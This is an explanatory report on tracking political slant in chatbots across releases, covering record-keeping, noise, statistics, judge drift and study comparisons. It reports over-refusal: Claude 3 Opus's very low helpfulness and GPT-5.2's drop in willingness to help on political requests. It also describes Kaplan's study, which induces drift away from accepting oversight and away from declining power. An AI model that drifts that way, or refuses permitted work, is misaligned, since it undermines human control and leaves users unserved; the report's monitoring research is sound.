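For the midterms, OpenAI had built in ChatGPT access to data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials. Most of the 34 recommendations favoured Democrats. The advice's average distance from neutral on the judges' scale rose from 0.60 points to 0.76.

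The questions had also changed, from "Who should I vote for?" to "Who should I have voted for?", so Princeton CITP cannot tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense. It also cannot show that losing the Democracy Works data caused the change in advice. A question such as "Which Senate candidate in Texas best matches my concern about the cost of living?" could have stayed the same in both rounds. One reason not to call the change in advice a general move to the left is that the average slant across a set of repeated news questions barely changed, from −0.93 before the vote to −0.92 after it. Both sets of results are preliminary and may change as the researchers refine their methods.

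Of the 34 voting recommendations, 17 came with memory off, so a monitor using clean accounts could have found the change in voting advice. It would have missed the pull towards each user's party. Real accounts can show that pull, but their histories change between rounds. ChatGPT reported past conversations about politics, elections or government for 41% of participants before the vote and 50% after it. Clean accounts with memory off are therefore the better main series for tracking a provider's changes over time, with occasional tests on real accounts to measure personalisation.

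### What to record

Someone who did not collect the answers should be able to work out later what produced them. For every answer, a usable record includes:

- The full text of the prompt and the answer, including refusals, error messages and cited sources. A monitor who had kept only slant scores could not have seen that ChatGPT stopped citing Democracy Works. The original text also allows rescoring if the method changes.
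- The model identifier. For a floating name, the record needs both that name and the exact version behind it, where the provider reveals it. Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a request that returns the full identifier for an alias. In an app, the monitor can only copy the name in the menu.
- The date and time, for comparison with the provider's announcements and the news.
- The settings, such as temperature, reasoning effort and maximum length. "Default" is too vague, because the provider can change the default.
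- The system prompt. Through the API, this is the text the monitor supplied, or a note that there was none. For an app, it is a dated copy of whatever the provider had published.
- The state of the account, including its plan, location, language, memory and custom instructions. Switching memory off does not make a user anonymous: according to Princeton CITP, models can often still see the person's full name and general location.
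- The search status. Wang and colleagues could not disable web search in Gemini, so they told it not to search. The record should distinguish an instruction of this kind from a real off switch.
- The version of the AI judge and its exact instructions.

Records from real accounts need extra care. Princeton CITP let participants read every answer and hide any part of it before sharing, and also used software to remove sensitive information. Researchers should mark where text was removed from such records.

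### Why past answers cannot be recovered

Once a provider retires a model, outsiders can no longer question it. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. GPT-4.1 and the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, are due to follow on 14 January 2027. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, such as those that follow ChatGPT. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, three months ahead. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown, but a monitor cannot count on that.

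Companies can retire a model from the app and the API at different times. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was retiring o3 from ChatGPT, but o3 remains available through the API until December. A monitor who didn't record o3's answers in the app could still question the API version, though the differences described above would apply.

The loss of an old version is harder to notice when users reach it through a floating name. When OpenAI points chat-latest at a new snapshot, the name no longer reaches the old one, which may have no dated identifier. Even if a dated version is still available, it can't reproduce an old answer from the app, because the system prompt, filters and search results from that day are gone. Open models are a partial exception, since anyone who saved the weights can run them again.

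A monitor therefore has to ask the questions while the system is still running. The comparison of Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 used answers collected from Grok 3 in February, so there was no need to reconstruct them in July. When a provider announces a retirement, the monitor should run the full question set on the old model and its replacement in the same week, to compare them directly with the same news and the same judge.

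Companies also retire the models that monitors use as judges. Kirgis and colleagues' study used the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI will shut down in December. Before a judge is shut down, a monitor should have the replacement judge score a large sample of old answers. Otherwise, a difference between the judges could look like a change in the chatbot.

### The case for standing monitoring

Nobody can know in advance which chatbot answers will matter later, so some researchers want to collect them continuously. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) propose systems that put the same questions to many chatbots every day or week and save the answers. A researcher who later wanted to know whether chatbots had affected an election could then look up how the chatbots were answering at the time. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published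 the article on 20 August but takes no institutional position.

The argument rests on four features of chatbots: they change between announced releases, their answers often disappear, they run inside larger software systems, and they adapt to the user.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, an early system of this kind that Metaxa helped to build. The system asks models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and records refusals. GPT-4.1 began refusing far more Israel-related text in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion as Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing abortion pills. According to Metaxa and Engler, the abortion refusals returned to their earlier level a week later, so a one-off audit could easily have missed them. They also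 cite a four-month study that found similar sudden changes in answers about the 2024 US election. They accept that the timing does not prove that a company decision caused the changes.

AI Watchman measures only refusals to repeat a text, and it works through the API. It can preserve answers and detect changes over time, but it can't show how a user's history or other parts of the app affect those answers. App tests and panels of real users can, but they collect answers more slowly, and panels require repeated recruitment.

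Cost is the first obstacle that Metaxa and Engler discuss. Their early research suggests that a reliable result needs 15 to 25 repeats of each prompt. At OpenAI's standard price of $50 per million output tokens (word fragments), asking GPT-6 Astra 100 questions 20 times each, with 500 tokens per answer, would cost $50 a round, or $2,600 a year if repeated weekly. Running all 3,121 AI Watchman passages 20 times would cost about $1,560 a round, or $81,000 a year. These sums cover one model in one language and exclude input tokens, judging the answers and staff. Longer reasoning would raise them, and OpenAI's half-price batch service would lower them. A small research group could therefore afford a narrow political monitor, but the broad system that Metaxa and Engler want probably needs shared funding.

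They ask AI companies for cheaper research access, and foundations and universities for shared infrastructure. They also want a future US administration to fund this work through the National Science Foundation. They argue that companies would benefit from better evidence about their products, but do not expect them to supply the data voluntarily, because social media companies often restricted researchers' access.

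Legal risk is the other obstacle. Some social media companies have taken legal action against public-interest researchers, and Metaxa and Engler expect that some AI companies may do the same. They want legislators to create a safe harbour to legally protect people who audit and monitor chatbots, and they urge universities to defend their researchers. Legal protection would matter most to people who test the apps, because automated questioning there may breach the terms of service.

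## Telling a real shift from noise

Two rounds of answers will almost always differ, even if the chatbot has not changed. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, warns that one model's results can differ between two runs of a test by more than the reported gap between two models. Anyone tracking shifts therefore has to measure this noise first.

### Where the noise comes from

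A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model is 60% likely to disagree with a proposition and otherwise agrees, two answers from it will conflict almost half the time.

Answers still vary when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this to batching. A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and so how it rounds them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also names the number and version of the graphics processors as causes. The effect is strongest in reasoning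 models, where a tiny early difference can grow into a different line of argument.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. It is therefore likely to be worst on questions where more than one answer has a substantial probability, including some contested political questions.

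A temperature of zero can also distort the measurement. Suppose a model's chance of giving the left-leaning answer falls from 55% to 45%. At temperature zero, the monitor would record a complete reversal. A much larger fall, from 95% to 55%, would not show. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises researchers to leave the temperature alone and ask each question several times.

Changes in wording also add noise, unless both rounds use the same paraphrases. Question order matters when several questions share a conversation, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this by sending each item as a separate, randomised request with no memory of the others. If a test has to present its items as a list, their order can add noise, as it probably did in Vasilyev's day-to-day comparisons.

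An AI judge usually adds only a little random noise. When Kaplan had a judge rescore 600 replies, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a judge at temperature zero repeated 96.5% of its answer classifications and 94.0% of its stereotyping labels.

An AI judge can score answers consistently but inaccurately. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average scores of three AI judges and three human raters on 100 political answers from the condition where the judges agreed least. The correlation was 0.626, so the human ratings accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the judges' scores.

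### Null tests and paired comparisons

A null test measures much of this noise at once by comparing two samples from one unchanged version as if they came from two releases.

The two samples in a null test should be as far apart as two real rounds would be. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about three percentage points between rented servers. A null test that takes ten minutes on one server would miss that variation. For weekly tracking, it is better to question a dated version one week and again the next, although the provider may have changed the software around the weights in between.

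The monitor should also subtract each question's old score from its new one. Some propositions draw left-leaning answers from nearly every model and others do not, and the subtraction removes these differences between questions, which are unrelated to whether a chatbot has shifted.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this can help. On a test of 164 programming problems, a researcher comparing two models' overall averages would need a gap of about 11 percentage points for statistical significance. Pairing the results by problem reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

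### How many questions and how many repeats

Suppose that a monitor scores every answer as −1 (left), 0 (no side) or +1 (right). For each of *n* questions, they average *k* answers from the old version and *k* from the new one, and subtract. The mean of the *n* differences is the estimated shift, and its variance is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + 2\sigma_r^2/k}{n}$$

Here σq is the spread (standard deviation) of the true shifts across questions, since a new version may move a lot on immigration and hardly at all on tax. The run-to-run spread, σr, is how much repeated answers to one question vary. Averaging *k* runs divides the run-to-run variance by *k*, and the 2 accounts for noise from both versions. This is a special case of Miller's formula, which allows the two models to have different amounts of noise and different numbers of runs. The square root of the variance is the standard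 error, roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true value.

Take σq = 0.4 and σr = 0.6 as illustrative values. Asking 62 questions, the length of the Political Compass Test, 100 times each gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 0.72/100}{62}} \approx 0.052$$

Asking 200 questions five times each gives a standard error of 0.039, which is more precise and takes about a sixth of the answers. More repeats would barely improve the 62-question test. Its standard error is 0.056 with 20 runs and would still be 0.051 with infinitely many, because repeating a question gives no information about the questions that the monitor did not ask.

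The first few repeats are more useful than later ones, and going from one run to five cuts the standard error by about 40%. Wang found that run-to-run noise typically exceeded the noise from the choice of questions, mostly on tests of mathematics and programming, so some averaging is usually worthwhile. For a fixed number of answers, though, the formula shows that adding questions always reduces the error more than adding repeats, and the practical limit is how many good questions someone can write.

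The standard error includes the σq term because the 62 questions stand in for all the political questions the monitor might have asked. If the claim covers only those 62, the term drops out and the standard error falls to 0.011. Wang compares this narrower case to a driving test with a published list of questions, where only the answers to those questions matter.

Whether a shift is statistically significant can depend on which of the two claims is being tested. Suppose the average shift is 0.06. For the 62 questions alone, that is 5.6 standard errors, and chance would produce a shift that large less than once in ten million tries. For politics in general, it is only 1.2 standard errors, which chance would produce about one time in four. Thousands of repeats, such as the 3,000 tests that Liu and colleagues ran on ChatGPT models, can therefore produce tiny p-values without showing that a chatbot's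 answers have shifted on politics in general.

A monitor can also make the narrow claim by accident. If they pool all 6,200 answers from each version, treating each answer rather than each question as independent, they get a standard error of 0.012, less than a quarter of the correct 0.052 for a general claim. Miller warns against this pooling because repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence.

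The same applies to paraphrases. Kaplan's test used six versions of each question, and the correlation between them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If ten questions are about immigration and the model's answers to them tend to shift together, the topic may be a better unit of analysis. Miller gives a formula for such clusters and found that ignoring them made the standard error a third of the correct size on one reading test where many questions shared a passage.

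### The smallest detectable shift

With the usual 5% threshold, a monitor calls a shift significant when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short half the time. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true shift has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

$$\text{smallest detectable shift} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE \approx 2.8 \times SE$$

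For the designs above, the results are:

| Questions × runs | Answers per version | Standard error, politics in general | Smallest detectable shift, politics in general | Smallest detectable shift, these questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 × 100 | 6,200 | 0.052 | 0.145 | 0.030 |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

A shift of 0.109 is equivalent to about 11 in every 100 answers moving one step to the right, for example from left-leaning to neutral. The 200-question test would usually miss a true shift half that size.

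A monitor should work out the smallest detectable shift before the first full round, using a pilot on two existing versions. The repeated answers give σr, and σq² is the variance of the question-by-question differences minus 2σr²/*k*. If the smallest detectable shift is larger than any the monitor expects or cares about, they need more questions.

### Kaplan's measurement method

Kaplan combined these methods and tested how well they worked. The study measured safety traits, not politics, in two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used 30 questions about self-interest (whether the model turns down power or resources it does not need), 30 about accepting human oversight, and 35 harmful requests. Another model labelled the replies, and the study defined drift as the change in the percentage labelled safe ("aligned").

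For the null test, 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then induced shifts of known size by training on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share that was subtly harmful. The baseline was the same model trained only on correct advice, so that the effects of training itself would not count as drift. With reasoning off, Qwen's aligned answers on self-interest fell by 5 points when a quarter of the training answers were harmful, 15 when half were, 30 when three quarters were and 43 when all were. Turning reasoning on hid most of that shift.

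Kaplan measured the judge's share of the noise by scoring the same replies twice, and the model's share by using the null test. In the six self-interest comparisons reported, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and the model's own randomness for 73% to 96%. The rest, up to 25%, was real variation between questions in how far the model had moved. In the worked example above, σq² falls within that range, at 18% of the variance when each question is asked once. More questions would therefore have improved Kaplan's precision much more than a better judge would.

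The smallest detectable drift on self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and between 6.5 and 11 points in the noisier comparisons. Smaller drifts were detectable for Qwen with reasoning on because about 95% of its answers were already aligned and so varied little. But a model near the top of the scale has almost no room to move up. Similarly, if a chatbot already gives the left-leaning answer every time, a multiple-choice test cannot record a further move to the left.

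When Kaplan found no significant drift, the study reported how large a drift was still possible. This bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Training Llama on prudent financial advice moved self-interest by −1.4 points, with a bound of 6.4, so a five-point change could not be ruled out. Qwen fell by about 5 points at the lowest of the four doses above, which was not statistically significant either, and the bound was 9.2. That fall was probably real, because larger doses moved the model steadily, so "no significant change" would have been a poor summary.

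Kaplan did not test closed models or providers' updates. The method should work for political answers, though the numbers may differ. Someone monitoring political answers can't train ChatGPT on known amounts of partisan text, but they could use the API to add a system prompt telling the model to lean slightly to one side, then check whether the score changes.

### False alarms from many comparisons

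Suppose a monitor tracks 12 topics on three providers' chatbots for 36 weeks. That gives 35 week-to-week changes for each topic and provider, or 12 × 3 × 35 = 1,260 tests. If none of the chatbots changed, about 63 of the tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. A monitor who published only the most striking results could report many shifts that never happened.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. An individual result then has to be about 4.1 standard errors from zero, which raises the smallest detectable shift of the 200-question design from 0.109 to 0.193. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. Zhang and Yang applied it to 11 main results, and an apparent shift with a p-value of about 0.045 was no longer significant.

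Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used the data to set the threshold for a real shift. In this type of test, the researcher randomly swaps the old and new version labels item by item, recalculates every comparison and records the largest shift. Repeating this many times shows how large the largest shift tends to be by chance. An observed shift counts as real only if it is larger than nearly all of the recorded ones.

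Results that stand out among many also tend to be exaggerated. In a preliminary run across seven traits, Kaplan found no significant change overall but a fall of about 18 points on self-interest. Kaplan then wrote new questions on self-interest and found a fall of 12 points. A monitor who notices a large shift on one topic should confirm it with new answers, and preferably new questions, before estimating its size.

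Checking a running total every day has a similar effect. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated the common industry practice of running a 5% test on recent data each time a new observation arrives. This practice raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If that claim is true, the chance that the bettor's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. A monitor can therefore check after every answer and raise the alarm only if the money has grown twentyfold.

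For weekly data, it also helps to check the following weeks. One odd week produces two suspicious changes in opposite directions, as the score moves away and then comes back, while after a step change the score stays at the new level.

### When the judge changes

The null test does not protect against a change of judge between rounds. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini judge the same research papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between the Claude versions and 53 between the Gemini versions. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on no more than five papers, so a monitor who checked only whether each judge agreed with itself would have missed the shift.

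Such changes are common, and their direction is hard to predict. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on student essays and found that the scores differed in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Zhang and Yang tested whether newer judges are harsher and found that a new version of Qwen was more lenient. In political monitoring, if a judge began to place every answer slightly further left, all the chatbots would appear to move left in the same week.

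The solution is to keep the original answers and rescore them all with one fixed judge, in mixed order and without dates. Li estimates that a strong judge costs $0.00156 per call of about 600 input tokens and 30 output tokens. At that price, rescoring a year of weekly rounds with 1,000 answers each would cost about $81, though long answers would cost more. An open model is the safest judge because nobody can retire it.

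Adjusting the old scores instead works only if the new judge has moved every score by a consistent amount. If it ranks the answers differently, no formula can turn the old scores into the new ones. Zhang and Yang also found that a new Mistral model gave 93% of research proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific explanation for each. A monitor who read a few of those explanations might not have noticed that the scores had become useless.

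Between full rescorings, the judge can score the same small set of old answers in every round. The answers don't change, so any lasting movement in their scores has to come from the judge. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli could detect four of the five judge changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Li used a set with human ratings and detected a change of judge version in all 60 runs. The set should consist of ordinary chatbot answers, because Zhang and Yang found that one judge change looked nearly three times as large on a specially constructed set as on ordinary material.

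Using the same judge for every version keeps changes in the judge from looking like changes in the chatbot, but the judge's consistent errors can still hide part of a real shift. Kaplan's judge recognised only 77% of known harmful medical answers. If it missed the same share for both versions, a true rise of 40 percentage points would appear as a rise of about 31.

A judge's faults can also depend on the style of the answer. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Claude models agreed with GPT-5 on 92% to 94% of the ratings. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the Claude and GPT-5 judges differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. If a new release began to answer like that, the choice of judge could determine whether it appeared more even-handed.

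A second judge from another company is a useful check if the monitor keeps the two sets of scores separate. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which studies answers about international conflicts, found that agreement between two judges was 0.89 after adjusting for systematic differences in their scores and 0.74 without the adjustment. Both judges could therefore show the same shift, but switching judges partway through would create a false one.

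### Would a reader notice?

Statistical significance shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation for a shift. With enough repeats of a fixed set of questions, a monitor can detect an average shift too small for anyone who asks each question once to notice, such as 0.03, which is equivalent to three answers in 100 moving by one step.

Even a shift of 0.109 is hard to see in single answers. If answers vary as much as in the worked example and scores are treated as continuous, the new version's answer would be to the right of the old one's about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no shift.

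A judge's scores may also exaggerate the differences people perceive. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), which concerns social bias, found that human ratings rose with the judge's but covered a narrower range. This may be partly because the raters saw summaries, not full answers. A monitor could test whether people perceive a shift by showing them old and new answers in random order and asking which is more right-wing.

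Ideally, the monitor decides before the first round how large a shift would matter, and reports each result against that figure. Suppose they choose 0.1, and 62 questions, each asked 100 times, show a shift of 0.03. For those questions, the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.05, so the shift is real but too small to matter. For political questions in general, the interval runs from −0.07 to +0.13, so there may have been no shift, or one large enough to matter.

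A small average change can hide large changes on individual questions. If ten questions out of 200 went from always left to always right and the rest stayed the same, the average would move by only 0.1. Anyone who asked about those ten subjects would see a complete reversal, so a monitor should publish the change on every question along with the average.

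## Comparing successive releases: what the studies of ChatGPT and its rivals found

Most claims that a chatbot has moved left or right come from comparing one release with the next. Researchers have done this most often with ChatGPT. Their studies suggest that GPT-4 answered closer to the centre than GPT-3.5, but their findings on later versions conflict.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two dated versions, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, on the Political Compass Test. The researchers ran the test 100 times in each scenario and also tested how well the models could imitate liberals and conservatives. GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social one, while GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.73. GPT-4 was 1.19 points further right and 1.34 points less libertarian, but still well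 inside the libertarian-left quadrant.

Much of this move may reflect GPT-4 expressing left-leaning views less strongly, rather than taking more right-leaning positions. GPT-3.5 chose one of the two "strongly" options in 31% of its answers and GPT-4 in only 3%. In Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction of the test, one step on the four-option scale moves the economic score by about 0.37 points on average, if the steps are equal. Suppose GPT-4 agreed and disagreed with the same propositions as GPT-3.5 but softened 28% of its answers by one step, or about five of the 18 economic answers. If all five leaned left, the economic score would move right by about 1.9 points. The same calculation for the social axis also gives about 1.9. Both figures are larger than the measured shifts, so softer answers alone could have produced them without GPT-4 changing sides on any proposition.

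The comparison also covers only 13 days, since the numbers at the end of the version names stand for 1 March and 14 March 2023. Weber and colleagues measured the difference between a cheaper model and a more capable one rather than a trend over time.

Liu, Panwang and Gu came closer to measuring a trend in *"Turning right?"* (2025), because they compared earlier and later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Hedrih's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (2025), the researchers collected 3,000 responses to the Political Compass Test from each model. They used three accounts, in case ChatGPT treated users differently, and left the randomness setting at its default. All the versions stayed in the libertarian-left quarter, but the newer ones were further right. The test has 62 questions, and repeating them, even this many times, reveals little about the models' politics in general.

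News reports by Hedrih, in March 2025, and Desmarais, in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*, described the shift as still in progress. But OpenAI released its dated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions between March 2023 and April 2024, so the study can cover at most about 13 months, ending nearly a year before Hedrih's article. When that article appeared, OpenAI had been offering GPT-4o for ten months. The study therefore cannot show which way ChatGPT was moving when people read the headlines.

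Liu and colleagues suggested that new training data, interaction with users or updates to the chatbot might have caused the shift. Desmarais quotes them as saying that such models "continually learn and adapt based on user feedback". A dated version can't do this because its weights are fixed, but OpenAI may use feedback when it trains the next one.

### Two opposite results for GPT-5.2

Two studies published in spring 2026 extended the comparison to GPT-5.2 and reached opposite conclusions.

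Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, compared 4,000 answers from dated versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using several prompts. They found clear political shifts between versions and concluded that newer models appear less left-leaning, though still biased. When they gave the models personality tests, the newer ones still produced progressive profiles. All four people who wrote the 2024 study also worked on this one, so the two studies' agreement about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is not independent confirmation.

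Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass Test. They wanted to know whether a shift measured in English would also appear in another language. These are the average scores:

| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Social, English | Social, Spanish |
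|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.77 | −1.72 | −4.15 | −4.24 |
| GPT-4o | −1.86 | −2.15 | −4.57 | −4.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.65 | −3.34 | −5.20 | −5.77 |

GPT-5.2 was the furthest left and the most libertarian in both English and Spanish. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, however, the score on the economic axis moved 0.90 points to the right in English and 0.43 points to the left in Spanish.

The shift in Spanish is small enough to be noise. Levy Yeyati and colleagues give no margin of error for differences between releases, but their margin for the effect of language on GPT-3.5 is about ±0.47 points. The effect of language is much less likely to be noise. Switching from English to Spanish moved GPT-3.5 to the right by 1.05 points (95% interval 0.57 to 1.51) and GPT-4o to the left by 0.28 (−0.51 to −0.03). The GPT-3.5 effect is 88% as large as the average economic gap between the three models in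 English. Part of it may come from the questionnaire's translation, because nobody has shown that the two official versions measure exactly the same thing. French also moved GPT-4o to the left, by 0.67 points.

The two studies may disagree about GPT-5.2 partly because they averaged different things. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran the test three times under each of six system prompts. One was neutral, and the other five told the model to answer as a supporter of an Argentine political tradition, such as Peronism or the libertarian movement of President Javier Milei. The scores in the table average all six. If GPT-5.2's neutral answers had moved one point to the right and nothing else had changed, the average would have moved by only 0.17. The average could also move left because a newer model plays a left-wing Peronist more convincingly. Using six prompts helped test whether language effects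 persist when the prompt changes, but it makes the averages a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see.

The measured shift also depends as much on GPT-3.5's score as on GPT-5.2's. Weber and colleagues put GPT-3.5 at −6.59 on the economic axis, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues put it at −2.77 in English. This 3.82-point gap is more than three times the difference that Weber and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the prompts and scoring probably account for much of the gap. A GPT-5.2 score of −3.65 is to the right of the first GPT-3.5 score and to the left of the second, so combining scores from different studies could reverse the direction of the apparent shift.

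Aksoy and colleagues published all their prompts and outputs, so someone could apply Levy Yeyati and colleagues' scoring to those answers and compare only the neutral prompts. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method. Until then, it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 is to the left or right of OpenAI's earlier models.

### Equal treatment rose and fell between releases

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested whether models treat paired subjects equally. They gave models the same requests about both subjects in each of 50 pairs, such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The requests asked for favourable and unfavourable accounts of each subject, in five phrasings that ranged from "Tell me how good X is" to "Argue that X is good".

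GPT-5.5 set out a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered to criticise particular doctrines or movements. Neither reply states a political position, so a political compass test would probably miss the difference.

Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge and calculated two scores:

- *Sentiment Consistency* compares the two replies in a pair. The judge looks for differences in framing, such as warnings added to only one side, and rates the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
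- *Helpfulness Consistency* rates each reply separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, and averages the ratings.

Phan and colleagues report both scores and their average as percentages, with higher being better. The second score's name is misleading because the judge rates each reply separately, so a model that was equally unhelpful to both sides would still score badly. They include it to stop a model from earning a high overall score by hedging on everything.

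The scores for some of the releases they tested were:

| Release | Average | Helpfulness Consistency | Sentiment Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 52.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 86.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.1% | 72.3% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 50.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.5% | 24.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.4% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
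| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 85.3% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| Grok 3 | 54.4% | 78.5% | 30.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5% | 87.6% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4% | 71.5% | 25.2% |

OpenAI's average rose by 24 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, lost most of that gain by GPT-5.2 and then recovered about two thirds of the loss. Comparing only GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 would have shown almost no change. Most of the fall after GPT-5 came from helpfulness, which dropped by 36 points, while Sentiment Consistency dropped by about seven. GPT-5.2 was much less willing to do what users asked on political subjects, but only slightly less balanced in its framing.

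Gemini shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Its helpfulness fell by 12.5 points between the two releases, and its framing barely changed. Claude 3 Opus had the most balanced framing of the Claude models but by far the lowest helpfulness, as one would expect from a model that was cautious about everything. Phan and colleagues scored only one Mistral release, Medium 3.5, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested only one recent Mistral model, so neither study can show whether Mistral's behaviour changed.

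None of these figures shows where a model sits between left and right, so a fall in consistency is not evidence that it has moved in either direction. A model that favoured the left in half of the pairs would get the same Sentiment Consistency score as one that favoured the right in half. The judge records which side each biased pair favours, so Phan and colleagues could have calculated a directional score from the same data, but their release comparison does not include one.

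The series also has no margins of error, so small differences, such as the three points between Claude Opus 4.6 (48.3%) and 4.7, may be noise. The scores also depend on which model is the judge. Phan and colleagues had four models judge the six current commercial systems, and GPT-5.5 came first when it judged itself but fourth under each of the other three judges. The gaps between the top four were small, but GPT-5.5's average ranged from 46.2% to 57.6% depending on the judge. The fall of nearly 22 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is larger than that 11.4-point range, but many differences between neighbouring releases are not.

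Averaging the two scores can also hide changes in each. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's app, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, but the average barely changed, going from 51.8% to 51.6%.

### The developers' own comparisons

OpenAI and Anthropic also measure political bias in their models, using different designs. OpenAI published its evaluation in October 2025. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the company wrote about 500 prompts in five variants with different political slants and graded each answer for bias. Phan and colleagues say the grading covers five kinds of bias but does not compare how much the model helps with opposing requests. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

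OpenAI's comparison between releases doesn't contradict a finding that GPT-5 leans left. The score measures how much bias an answer shows, so it can fall because answers to hostile questions became calmer, even if the model would still pick the same side when forced to choose. The result also depends on a definition of bias and a grading model that OpenAI chose. To check it, an outsider would need the same prompts and grader, as well as the older models, which OpenAI is retiring.

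Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposite sides of a dispute and checks whether the model treats them alike. It counts helping both sides as even-handed, and also declining both when the request is unacceptable. In November 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 96% for Grok 4 and 89% for GPT-5. The company published the paired requests, so other researchers could rerun the test on later models, and Phan and colleagues did so:

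| Model | Even-handedness in the outside rerun |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% |

The rerun broadly supports Anthropic's claim that Claude treats the two sides alike, but it gives no evidence that Claude does so better than its main rivals. Between Anthropic's test and the rerun, xAI's score fell from 96% for Grok 4 to 53% for Grok 4.3, while the scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models changed by only one and five points, respectively. A different judge can change such scores, but it is unlikely to have lowered Grok's by 43 points while barely changing the others. Running both Grok models together with the same judge would test whether the model itself had changed.

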